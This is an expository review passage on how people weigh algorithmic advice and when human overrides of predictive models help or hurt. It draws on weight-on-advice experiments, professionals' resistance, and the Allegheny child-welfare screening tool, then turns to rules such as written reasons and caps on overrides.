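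| Forecasts on offer | Chose them when fixed | Chose them when adjustable by up to 5 percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant's | 21% | 41% |
| The model's | 46% | 69% |

Letting participants adjust the forecasts raised their acceptance of the person's forecasts about as much as the model's, so the appeal of control isn't specific to machines. More than half of the participants rejected the fixed model, but participants overall were more than twice as likely to accept it as to accept a person with the same stated error, which is algorithm appreciation by the strict definition.

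### Weight on advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people move towards advice instead of asking them to accept or reject it. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a second estimate. The measure is

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If someone guesses 143, gets advice of 163 and moves to 152, the weight is 9/20, or 0.45.

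In the first experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph. They all received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 earlier participants and a pound below the actual weight. Because averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully attribute the advice either to other people or to an algorithm. The average weight on advice was 0.30 when participants were told it came from people and 0.45 when they were told it came from an algorithm, so a person who first guessed 143 pounds would typically have moved to 149 in the first case and 152 in the second.

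Logg and colleagues found that people also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to other people's when forecasting the chart positions of songs (0.37 versus 0.21) and when guessing how attracted one stranger would be to another (0.38 versus 0.26). They also asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected participants to give less weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from other people.

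Participants knew almost nothing about the algorithm and may have assumed that algorithms usually draw on more data than a group of strangers does. If so, their algorithm appreciation reflected a reasonable guess about quality rather than a preference for algorithms in themselves.

People can also show algorithm appreciation and still give algorithms too little weight. In another experiment, 671 people received advice either from one person, chosen at random from 314, or from an algorithm based on the estimates of all 314. To be as accurate as possible, they should have given the single person's advice a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of nearly 1. They gave the person's advice 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they fell much further short of the right weight for the algorithm, even though they gave it more weight than the person.

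Logg and colleagues tested how much people's choice of an algorithm depends on whose judgement is the alternative. They used the airline task from *Algorithm Aversion* but showed participants no results beforehand. 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, so the difference came from how people regarded themselves.

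### Which tasks people trust to an algorithm

The two teams' findings are compatible. Most people in Logg's experiments had no chance to see the algorithm err, and the people in Dietvorst's experiments who had not seen it err also preferred it or were indifferent. But other experiments have found that people prefer human judgement even when they have not seen the algorithm err, and this preference seems to depend on the type of task.

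*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI to humans, by 0.27 standard deviations, when AI seemed more capable than people and the task did not seem to need a personal approach. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. The overall aversion found in this research therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers study.

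MIT Sloan gives sales forecasting as an example of a task people would rather leave to AI, yet sales planners often adjust their software's predictions. Most people may prefer the software's forecast to someone else's but prefer their own to either. They may also override software they say they prefer, since the meta-analysis found that appreciation was stronger in what people said than in what they did.

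The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* casts doubt on the idea that people trust algorithms with objective tasks and humans with subjective ones. Thirteen coders rated how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each context involved, and no combination of factors that included these ratings significantly predicted appreciation. Logg's experiment on romantic attraction, a highly emotional subject, fits this result. Appreciation seems to depend on whether people think the algorithm is better at the task and whether they think each case needs individual treatment.

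This explanation may be partly circular. Coders, not the participants, judged how capable AI seemed in each context, and coders who share the public's opinions about AI will tend to rate it in line with the public's preferences. The results also vary widely within each kind of context. Even where the conditions favoured AI, four in five new results would be expected to fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some studies would still find aversion.

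### Whether chatbots have changed the balance

All the studies in that meta-analysis date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. Two other meta-analyses from 2025 suggest that resistance is changing. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, report a "small, decreasing reluctance to accept AI" across 287 results from over 119,000 people. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) puts consumers' average aversion at 0.21 standard deviations over two decades of experiments, and describes this aversion as changing rapidly and often resulting from how researchers study it.

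The balance has probably moved somewhat towards acceptance, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem. Later experiments differ from earlier ones in their tasks and in the AI they describe, as well as in their participants' experience. AI has also improved, so people ought to give it more weight than before, and declining reluctance doesn't tell us whether their weights have become more accurate. Nor does the popularity of chatbots settle the matter, since someone who asks a chatbot for advice may have had nobody else to ask. *AI aversion or appreciation?* even found stronger aversion in countries where more people use the internet, which is hard to square with the idea that familiarity alone makes people accept AI. (Those countries differ in many other ways, of course.)

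### Why professionals resist

Most of this evidence comes from students, consumers and people recruited online, but organisations mostly give discretion to professionals. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 American national security professionals, who forecast more often in their jobs. Both groups estimated a person's weight and the probabilities of three events, such as whether Britain would formially begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as algorithmic. The professionals discounted advice in general, giving it little weight under either label.

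This seems to have made the professionals less accurate. The researchers scored each probability by its squared error, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). An 80% forecast for an event that then happens scores 0.08. The professionals and the online participants were about equally accurate when the advice was labeled as human, but the online participants were more accurate when it was labeled as algorithmic. However, the comparison covers only three events, and the advice was badly wrong on one of them. It gave a 12% chance to sanctions over a cyber attack, and the sanctions were imposed just before the deadline. The experiment is therefore better evidence that experts discount advice than of how much accuracy they lose by doing so.

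Dietvorst and colleagues cite a similar result from 1986, when Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen found that people who knew more about a subject relied less on a decision rule and performed worse. They also cite a 2009 survey in which only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms to make clinical predictions.

Professionals may resist algorithms partly because they have to answer for bad decisions, and other people may not accept following the software's advice as an excuse. In research that Dietvorst and colleagues mention, people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. A doctor who ignores the software could therefore be sensibly protecting her reputation. In bail courts, though, fear of blame may encourage judges to follow an algorithm's recommendation.

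Professional identity may also matter, because an experienced forecaster's standing depends on a skill that the model could make less valuable. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion is stronger among people whose forecasts an algorithm threatens to replace. Their evidence is that participants were quicker to replace a stranger's forecasts than their own, but those participants' careers were not at stake.

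Professionals also often object that an algorithm cannot treat each case as unique. Laypeople seem to agree when the case is a person. Participants in the admissions task thought they were better than the model at treating each student individually and at detecting exceptions, but those in the airline task claimed no such advantage with states. The objection is partly right, since broken-leg cases do exist, but it justifies an override only when the professional has found a specific exception, not when they just have a general sense that everyone is different. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that most writing about these motives relies on anecdotes, so it isn't clear how much each motive contributes.

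### Scores in a real admissions office

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on how much professionals respond to a score in their ordinary work. It covered 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The researchers built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission from the university's past decisions, much as Goldberg had modelled psychologists' ratings. The models were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88 in one test. But because one was trained on an extra year of data, they gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

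Each applicant had two scores, and admissions officers saw one of them, picked at random, next to the application. If the officers relied heavily on the score, applicants would have had a better chance of admission when the higher one was shown. The difference was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the true difference could easily be zero.

Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions, which is a little too strong. The 95% interval for the effect extends to about 1.1 percentage points, and the officers admitted only about 4% of these applicants when they saw the lower score. Seeing the higher score could therefore have improved an applicant's chances by as much as a quarter. But the officers clearly weren't deferring to the score they saw.

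The result isn't evidence of aversion either. The officers may have ignored the score, or they may have used it but treated a difference of a point or two as meaningless, and the researchers say they can't tell which from their study design. The university had introduced the scores as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, not as recommendations. Recommendations did sway the mid-Atlantic bail judges. We also can't say whether the admissions officers were right to keep their own view, since there is no agreed correct answer about whom a university should admit.

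Lee and colleagues note that Virginia's judges relied less on their sentencing tool over time. This decline is consistent with people losing faith in a model after seeing it err, but the judges may have had other reasons, such as disagreeing with the policy behind the tool.

### Following a wrong recommendation

The opposite failure is overreliance, or automation bias, in which people accept a wrong recommendation although they could have noticed the error. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes how it can result from unreflective appreciation, when people defer to an algorithm despite knowing something that contradicts it. The inexperienced radiologists who usually gave a wrong mammogram rating when the AI suggested one are probably an example. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova (2024) in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely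 to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

The same person can easily reject too many correct recommendations and accept too many wrong ones. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a loan officer accepts its recommendation in 80 cases and overrides it in 20. Her acceptance rate looks ideal because it matches the model's accuracy. But if 15 of her overrides reverse correct recommendations and only 5 reverse wrong ones, she has also accepted 15 wrong recommendations, and she is right in only 70 cases.

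The way an organisation presents a model can also push similar people towards either failure. In the first experiment of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 68% of the people who had to choose between a fixed model and their own forecasts rejected the model. Everyone in that group made forecasts without seeing the model's, and their forecasts differed from the model's by 18.7 percentiles on average. Other participants, randomly assigned, saw each of the model's forecasts before making their own and were free to ignore it. Their forecasts differed from the model's by only 8.2 percentiles on average.

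Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that these people anchored on the number they saw, starting from it and not moving far enough away. Anchoring helped because the model was more accurate than they were, and no one's average error exceeded 28 percentiles. Anchoring on a bad forecast would have made their estimates less accurate. A person may therefore refuse to hand a decision to an algorithm and still let its numbers shape nearly every judgement, without checking which are wrong.

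Some professionals do distinguish correct risk scores from incorrect ones. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova of a child welfare hotline where the displayed risk score was sometimes an incorrect estimate. Workers were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation in those cases, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

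## When the person knows something the model does not

The hotline workers who overrode wrong scores could see records that had not reached the model. Having information the model lacks is the best reason to override a prediction. In the standard example, from Meehl's 1954 book, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

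A broken leg justifies the override because it is decisive, since hardly anyone with a fresh fracture goes to the cinema, whatever their age or habits. It is also easy to verify, as two people looking at the plaster cast would agree. The formula omits it because it is so rare that a sample of a few hundred people might not include a single case. Rarity also limits how much such overrides can improve accuracy. If one case in 200 involves a broken leg, someone who catches every one and changes no other prediction raises accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

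Meehl's example is much narrower than the claim that everybody is unique. Meehl quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who thought it a fallacy to reason that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport thought that this delinquent will either certainly reoffend or certainly not, and that someone who knew all the causes could say which. That may be true, but an interviewer doesn't know all the causes, whereas the observer in Meehl's example needs to know only one.

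Kahneman's exception, the borrower with a past arrest for fraud, meets these conditions only in part. According to Relihan, he gave it as an example of the emergencies in which people should act as a fail-safe. Such arrests are fairly rare and easy to check, but an arrest is not a conviction, and many people who have been arrested for fraud would repay. Suppose the model estimates a 5% chance of default and an arrest triples the odds, raising the chance to about 14%. If a default costs the bank nine times what it earns on a good loan, the bank should refuse anyone above 10%, so it should override the model and refuse this loan. If the model's estimate were 2%, the same arrest would raise the chance to only about 6%, and the bank should still lend.

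A bank can also look up arrests for every applicant. If arrests predict default, the bank can add them to the model, which will then give them the same weight each time. People may weigh them inconsistently. The relevance of an old record is also easier to dispute than that of a leg broken this morning. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a child-welfare worker who said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

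### Why people see too many broken legs

A vivid detail can feel decisive even when it is only mildly informative or the model has already counted it. Over half of the reasons that federal probation officers gave for their overrides were things the model had already counted. Decisive facts that the model lacks, known as "broken legs", are so rare that even a small tendency to see them where they don't exist does more harm than spotting the real ones does good.

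Suppose 5 cases in 1,000 are real broken legs, and a manager catches all of them. She also wrongly sees a broken leg in 5% of the other cases, or about 50. If the model is right in 80% of those, she reverses 40 correct predictions and fixes 10 wrong ones. In total, her overrides correct 15 errors and create 40. To break even, she could mistake no more than about one ordinary case in 120 for a broken leg.

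People who override a model, including judges and recruiters, seldom learn what would have happened if they had followed it, so they are unlikely to discover whether the override was a mistake. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) points out that call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did not learn what happened to any family after making their recommendation.

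If unusual facts about a case prompted most overrides, we would not expect overrides to follow the calendar. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) studied caseworkers in St. Louis who assign homeless households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. The caseworkers departed from the usual pattern of assignments most often on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. When they departed from it, they tended to favour whichever service had free places. This is only weak evidence of poor judgement, because staffing and intake schedules could explain the timing and using a free place is sensible. The researchers also inferred the usual pattern from past assignments instead of observing a recommendation.

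### A test for private information

Researchers can test whether people who override know something the model does not. They hold the model's score fixed and ask whether the override still predicts the outcome, for example with the equation

log odds of the outcome = a + b × score + c × override

where "override" is 1 if the person raised the risk and 0 if they left it alone. If c is above zero, people whose risk level was raised had worse outcomes than others with the same score.

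Overrides may lower accuracy even when the person knows something the model does not. The federal probation officers may have spotted some real extra risk, but they raised people's risk levels too far.

A positive result can also come from facts the model already has. If the formula gives a recorded fact too little weight, or the screen shows only a broad range of scores, a person can improve on the score just by reading the file. To rule this out, researchers have to control for the recorded facts as well as the score.

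A test may find no benefit from overrides even when some rest on real knowledge, because many bad overrides can outweigh a few good ones. For instance, about 10% of bail judges beat the algorithm, but an average over all judges doesn't show this. The test also needs outcomes that the decision itself hasn't hidden or changed, as can happen with detention or closer supervision.

### A hotline that displayed the wrong scores

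Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When somebody reports possible neglect, a call worker recommends whether to send an investigator, and a supervisor reviews the decision. According to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, staff working without the tool did not investigate 27% of the highest-risk cases but did investigate 48% of the lowest-risk ones. Its first version used county records to predict whether a child would be the subject of another report or enter foster care, and displayed a score from 1 to 20. If the foster-care score was 18 or more, the screen showed a flag, and staff needed a supervisor's explicit approval not to investigate.

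For more than a year, a technical fault made some database queries return zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from wrong inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. Most were the same or close. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff sent an investigator to almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and to about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations suggest that staff were right to investigate the understated cases more often. More than half of the investigated families with understated scores later received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

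Staff did take the tool into account, so they did not avoid its errors simply by ignoring it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a longer paper by the same team, shows this with 23,626 calls from before and after the tool was introduced. The share of cases investigated rose from 65% to 77% where the correct score called for a flag, and fell from 61% to 49% in other cases.

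Fogliato and colleagues also held fixed the correct score, the month, the worker and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the screen had understated the risk as when it had shown the correct score. If staff had only worked out the correct score, those odds would have been equal. Among investigated cases, the odds that the county then provided services or reopened an old case were about 2.8 times as high when the score had been understated. The errors were not random, and the cases with understated scores seem to have been riskier than even the correct score implied. Staff apparently noticed this extra risk, which is what the test for private information is meant to detect. But the later outcomes exist only for families the county investigated, and providing services is another official's decision, not a direct measure of harm to the child.

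Staff corrected far fewer errors in the other direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff still investigated 57% of the cases that the tool had flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged cases. In the longer paper, fewer of the mistakenly flagged families went on to receive services, which suggests that false flags caused needless investigations, but there were only 41 such cases. The need for a supervisor's approval and the fear of missing an abused child may both have discouraged corrections.

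In most of these overrides, workers caught a faulty input rather than a broken leg, a fact the model was never built to use. The correct records were on the county's system, where staff could look them up, and the tool would have used them if its queries had worked. Many of the workers had learned the job before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* finds that less experienced hotline workers' decisions follow the score more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without it. The hotline's staff may therefore become worse at catching faults as senior workers leave, although people who follow the score closely may still notice its errors.

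### The dispute over racial disparities

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked what would have happened if the same tool had decided alone, sending an investigator whenever the score was 15 or more.

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
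| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

The researchers also watched and interviewed 13 staff members, who described facts they thought the tool missed. One said that it did not consider the allegation, even if the caller reported that the father had killed the mother in front of the children. In one case the score was 20, the maximum, but the child was already in custody, so the worker saw no use in an investigation. This is close to a real broken-leg case, at least if no other child lived in the home.

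An Associated Press story about the research started a public argument. In WHYY's version, *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, county officials called the research "hypothetical" and said that staff can always override the tool. Medical Xpress (2022) quoted Logan Stapleton, one of the researchers, as saying that the county's own claims about accuracy and disparity were misleading. A City Journal opinion piece argued that the story misrepresented the research and ignored explanations other than bias, such as differences in family structure.

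Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", since nobody designed it to work without people. Using 79,725 calls from 2010 to 2019, they compare decisions before and after its introduction and find that the gap between Black and white families narrowed by about 3 points, from 11. (Two of the three authors belonged to the team that developed the tool.)

The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Staff with the tool had a smaller gap than the tool would have had alone, and a somewhat smaller gap than staff had before they had it. Cheng and colleagues' figure of 20 points is on the high side, because a cut-off of 15 gives one of the largest gaps among the cut-offs they tried. Fogliato and colleagues, who had the tool select as many cases for investigation as staff did, put its gap at 15 points.

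Neither comparison shows that staff saw something the tool had missed, because random reversals would also have narrowed the gap. Staff disagreed with the tool about a third of the time. Reversing a random third of its decisions would have pulled both groups' rates towards 50% and cut the gap from 20 points to about 7.

In the same study, the tool's decisions alone would have been more accurate than those of staff using it, matching later events in 51.0% of cases compared with 46.5%. An investigation counted as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or was the subject of another report within two months. But staff told the researchers they were judging whether a child was safe now, not predicting these events. The decision also affects the outcome, since a child is less likely to enter foster care without an investigation. The figures therefore don't show whether the overrides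 were bad predictions or good judgments about immediate safety.

### A trial that used hospital records

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, measured harm more directly by linking children to hospital records. In their randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, teams of social workers deciding which reports to investigate could see a similar tool's score for some families but not for others. Access to the score reduced children's hospital visits for injuries by 6 percentage points, or 29%, although the teams investigated the same share of families with or without it.

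That result shows that the tool helped people, but not that people improved on the tool. There is also evidence that they did, because teams with access to the score could pick out, among the children the tool rated as high risk, those who would come to little harm. People with the tool also did about as well as the researchers' best-case estimate for the tool deciding alone, or better, though that estimate is imprecise. Part of their advantage may come from the choice of outcome. The tool predicted removal to foster care, while the trial measured harm, which is closer to what the social workers were trying to prevent.

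The teams' notes suggest how they did this. When they could see the score, they paid more attention to what was new in the call and to which adult had custody. The score already summarised the family's history, so the teams may have put less effort into looking that up and more into what the tool did not cover. This is a much better division of labour than in the chest X-ray experiment, where radiologists and the AI both judged the same image.

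### Models that are out of date

A model can also be wrong because the world has changed since its training data was collected. The first Allegheny tool was trained on calls made between April 2010 and July 2014. Changes to Pennsylvania law that took effect at the end of 2014 widened the definition of child abuse and required more kinds of people to report it. So when the tool came into use in 2016, it was scoring calls made under different rules from the ones in its training data. The county updated the model in November 2018 and again in January 2019, the second time because the available data had changed.

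Staff may notice such a change long before anyone can retrain the model. A model that predicts foster care within two years needs two years of new outcomes to learn from, while a call worker can notice within weeks that the calls are different. Sales staff with recent market news have the same advantage over software that extrapolates from past sales. Overriding also becomes easier to justify as a model gets worse. If a model is 80% accurate, a person must be at least four times as likely to override a wrong prediction as a right one to avoid lowering accuracy. If the model's accuracy falls to 60%, one and a half times as likely is enough.

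An outdated model makes the same kind of mistake in many cases, and individual overrides will correct only the mistakes that somebody notices. If risk has risen for everyone, the model still ranks people correctly, and the organisation can move the cut-off. If risk has risen for one group, a temporary adjustment for that group would be more consistent than letting each worker decide when to override.

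A person may also know something the model does not when a case is unlike those in the training data or has little data behind it. The Allegheny tool displayed no score for about 7% of calls because it had too little information. Nine of the 13 staff whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed thought that the tool scored families too high if they had a long record with public services, and too low if they had little record, for instance because they used private therapists. The staff may have been partly wrong about the cause, since county documents state that receiving public benefits went with a lower score for 45% of families. Still, a low score is weaker evidence of low risk when a family has few records than when its records show little cause for concern.

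### Models that can read the notes

Meehl's formula could not use the broken leg because it had no input for it and no past cases to learn from. A language model needs neither, because if somebody types that the man has broken his leg, it can use general knowledge about broken legs to predict that he will stay at home. Such a model can therefore use even a rare fact, as long as somebody has recorded it.

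A lot of what staff know is already in writing. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compares caseworkers' notes with scores from the risk tool they used, which more than 30 American states had adopted. It finds that the scores did not reflect what the caseworkers had written about a family's risk. The new details that helped the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial came largely from the hotline's record of the call. A model given that record could use those details too.

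In the fact-checking experiment, overrides slightly helped GPT-4o, which could not search the web, but the researchers expected them to hurt GPT-5.6 Sol, which could. The newer model is also better in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the expected difference comes from its having access to the same information as the people overriding it.

Some knowledge will stay private, such as a frightened tone of voice that nobody writes down or information that arrives after the model has run. A model that reads the notes also creates a new problem, because they contain the writer's impressions as well as facts. If a caseworker writes that a mother "seemed evasive", the model may raise its score, and the caseworker may then take the higher score as confirmation. The caseworker would then be counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did, and this becomes more likely as people and models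 share more of their evidence.

An agency could find out how much its staff know that isn't on file by repeating the test above with a model that uses everything on file. If overrides predicted outcomes after controlling for the old score but don't after controlling for the new one, what the staff knew was already on file.

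## Who should have the last word, and under what rules

When staff know things that aren't on file, an agency can let them override the model, or it can ask them for those facts and let the model decide. Relihan reports that Kahneman preferred the second arrangement, with a person overriding the model only in an emergency. His best argument is that people recognise relevant facts well and combine them badly. But somebody still has to decide what counts as an emergency, and people see exceptional cases more often than they occur.

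McAfee and Brynjolfsson would keep people in the loop. McAfee told Big Think that if he had cancer, he would not want a "digital oncologist" that no human could override. In passages that Collins quotes, the two advise companies to compare the accuracy of overrides with that of the algorithm over time and, if the overrides do worse, to start by telling people their true success rate. This comparison lets a company find out whether its own overrides help without having to settle whether overrides help in general.

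Defenders of discretion object that accuracy is the wrong measure of a decision, or at least not the only one. Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, sets out their case before criticising the laws that rely on it. Judges, teachers and social workers apply vague and conflicting policies to people whose situations no legislator foresaw. They have to treat everyone alike while responding to each person's circumstances, and there is no objectively correct balance between the two. A judge who frees a man because his sick mother depends on him is striking that balance. Predictive validity does not measure this balancing, or people's ability to argue with an official, ask for her reasons and hold her responsible for the result.

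This argument supports discretion over decisions much more strongly than discretion over predictions. A court could leave the risk score unchanged and ask the judge to record separately whether she disputes the predicted risk or accepts it and is releasing the defendant for another reason. The court could then check the accuracy of her judgment only in the cases where she disputed the risk. The separation would be imperfect because a score can affect how much a judge cares about risk. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public who saw a risk score gave risk more weight, relative to other considerations, in simulated bail and sentencing decisions.

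Judges can also use discretion to be harsher. Lee and colleagues describe Albright's finding that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the recommended default in favour of harsher bail conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

### How many overrides it takes to judge a person

If a manager reverses 20 of a model's yes-or-no predictions and 12 of the reversals turn out to be right, that is only weak evidence that she improves on the model. When both kinds of error are equally bad, she improves on it if more than half her reversals are right. But someone whose reversals are right only half the time in the long run would still get 12 or more out of 20 right about 25% of the time.

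A company that wants to reserve overrides for people with a good record has to set a pass mark. The table uses a mark that someone with a long-run success rate of 50% would reach only 5% of the time. It shows roughly how many scored overrides someone with a higher success rate needs for an 80% chance of reaching that mark.

| Long-run share of overrides that are right | Scored overrides needed |
|---|---|
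| 55% | 620 |
| 60% | 160 |
| 70% | 40 |

A manager who handles 1,000 cases a year and overrides 5% of them would take more than three years to reach 160 overrides, and by then the company may have replaced the model. Some managers will also pass by luck. If 10 managers in 100 are right 60% of the time and the other 90 are right half the time, about 8 of the 10 and 4 or 5 of the 90 will pass, so more than a third of those who earn the right to override will be right only half the time. That is still much better than letting all 100 override. Bail judges do seem to differ in skill, so there is some basis for making people earn the right to override, but the process will be slow wherever overrides are rare.

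An agency can evaluate a reason for overriding faster than it can evaluate an individual officer. If 50 officers each make 20 overrides a year and a quarter of all overrides cite the same reason, after one year the agency has 250 overrides for judging that reason but only 20 for judging each officer.

To score a recruiter's decisions to reject applicants the model recommended, a company would have to hire a random share of those applicants anyway. Otherwise, the recruiter's score would depend only on the people she hires, and she could protect it by rejecting anyone she was unsure about.

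McAfee hopes that people will make fewer mistakes once they see which of their past decisions were wrong. Feedback did not have this effect in Lim and O'Connor's forecasting experiment. A company that tracks the accuracy of overrides should therefore be ready to withdraw the right to override, not just publish the results.

### Ratings, reasons and caps

Kahneman's arrangement needs a way to get impressions into the model. An interviewer could rate each applicant from 1 to 10 on a few fixed qualities before seeing the test score. The company could then use data on the people it hired to fit a formula that predicts later performance from the ratings and test scores. McAfee and Brynjolfsson recommend something similar.

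The evidence for this design is fairly good. In Yu and Kuncel's study, adding up psychologists' ratings worked better than using their overall judgements, and a formula that combined radiologists' estimates with an AI's could have worked well. But when the human's impression predicts little, including it improves only slightly on the model alone, and the main benefit of the formula is preventing the much larger loss from giving the impression too much weight. An interviewer who badly wants to hire someone can also rate that person 10 on everything. And a rare fact, such as a broken leg, still needs a separate procedure because there are too few past cases to estimate its weight.

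For those cases, an organisation can require a written reason. Real broken-leg cases are easy to write down and check, while a vague feeling about an interview is not, so the requirement should discourage the worse overrides most. But it isn't enough in practice, since federal probation officers had to give reasons too and mostly cited factors the score already included. A stricter rule could reject any reason based on those factors. The online experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues supports this, as it encouraged people to override only for information the algorithm lacked. Green lists written reasons and supervisors' approval among the measures that agencies have adopted but researchers still need to evaluate.

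A cap limits the number of overrides rather than their content. Pokharel and colleagues worked out how a caseworker should use a fixed number of overrides when cases arrive one at a time. She should override only if the gain in the current case is at least as large as the gain she can expect from saving the override for later. With one override and two cases left, that expected gain is the average gain from overriding in the last case, including the possibility that overriding would achieve nothing.

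Pokharel and colleagues prove that how often the caseworker should override depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not its scale. Suppose an override gains nothing in half of all cases and 10 units of welfare in the other half. Saving the override is worth 5 on average, so she should use it on the first case where it gains 10. Now suppose an override gains nothing in 50% of cases, 10 in 40% and 100 in 10%. Saving it is worth 4 + 10 = 14 on average, so she should pass up a gain of 10 in the hope of getting 100. If every gain doubled, the value of waiting would double too, and she would make the same choices. She should be more willing to save the override when rare cases matter far more than ordinary ones, as in Kahneman's emergencies.

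In their model, the caseworker always knows exactly how much an override would gain, and overrides never do harm, so the model can't show whether a cap would make real predictions more accurate. The example of careless overrides supports a cap more directly. The manager who reversed 150 predictions at random lost about 90 correct calls, and under a cap of 50 she would have lost about 30. A cap would help further if she could tell which overrides were better founded, because she could keep those and drop the rest. Sales planners' larger adjustments were more often in the right direction than their smaller ones, which suggests that some people can tell. A small allowance may also be enough for people to accept a model, since participants in Dietvorst's experiments did so almost as readily when they could change it only slightly as when they could change it more.

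Under the cap, staff will run out of overrides when a change in the law makes a model wrong in hundreds of cases. Staff who can't change the result may also change the inputs, for instance by scoring a man's drug use more harshly to raise his total. Lee and colleagues describe research by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin in a police department and a criminal court, where algorithmic tools tended to move discretion to less visible parts of the work rather than remove it.

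### Choosing which cases people decide

An organisation can also use the model's prediction when its confidence is high and send the other cases to people. The fact-checking experiment supports this, because participants did better than GPT-4o only when its confidence was low. The rule works only if people do better on the uncertain cases, which may be hard for everyone. It also fails in the situation for which Kahneman wanted a fail-safe. If a model has no data on a man's broken leg, it will predict with high confidence that he is going to the cinema, so the case will never reach a person.

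*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, by Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess of Stanford, starts from how people respond to advice. A manager may follow a recommendation to hire or reject an applicant, ignore it, or do the opposite. Advice matters only when it changes a decision, so a company should tailor its advice to the applicants about whom the manager will listen. The best advice for this group can differ from the best decision for applicants in general, and for some applicants the company may do best to offer no advice.

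For example, suppose 100 applicants have the same test results, and 60 of them would do well. An algorithm deciding alone should hire them all, and would be right 60 times. But a manager has interviewed them and is sure she wants 50, whom she will hire whatever the algorithm recommends. Of those 50, 45 would do well. She is unsure about the other 50, of whom only 15 would do well.

| Advice given for all 100 applicants | Correct decisions |
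|---|---|
| "Hire" | 60 |
| None, and she guesses when unsure | about 70 |
| "Don't hire" | 80 |

Of 100 people with these test results, 60 would do well. The best advice is still to reject them, because the manager will follow it only when she is unsure, and most of the people she is unsure about would not do well. If she began to follow it every time, she would reject all 100 and be right about only 40. A company that uses this design should therefore explain that the advice is for when she is unsure, and check that she keeps using it that way.

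McLaughlin and Spiess tested several versions of algorithmic advice in an online experiment where each participant made 25 hiring decisions. The best version was designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are uncertain. Participants who received it did better than people without advice and better than the best algorithm on its own. In a review that their paper cites, people with an algorithm's help outperformed both people alone and the algorithm alone in only 16 of 53 articles. But the applicants in the experiment were hypothetical, and a real manager may be sure of herself in cases where her private information is worthless.

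It also matters when people see the algorithm's advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge defendants in simulated cases and showed them an AI system's advice either before or after they made their own judgement. Wrong advice affected their judgements, particularly when they saw it first. Green considers it promising to make people commit to a preliminary decision. An early commitment protects them from a bad model but may reduce the benefit of a good one, since participants in one of Dietvorst's experiments forecast better when they anchored on the model's number.

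### Monitors who missed the largest errors

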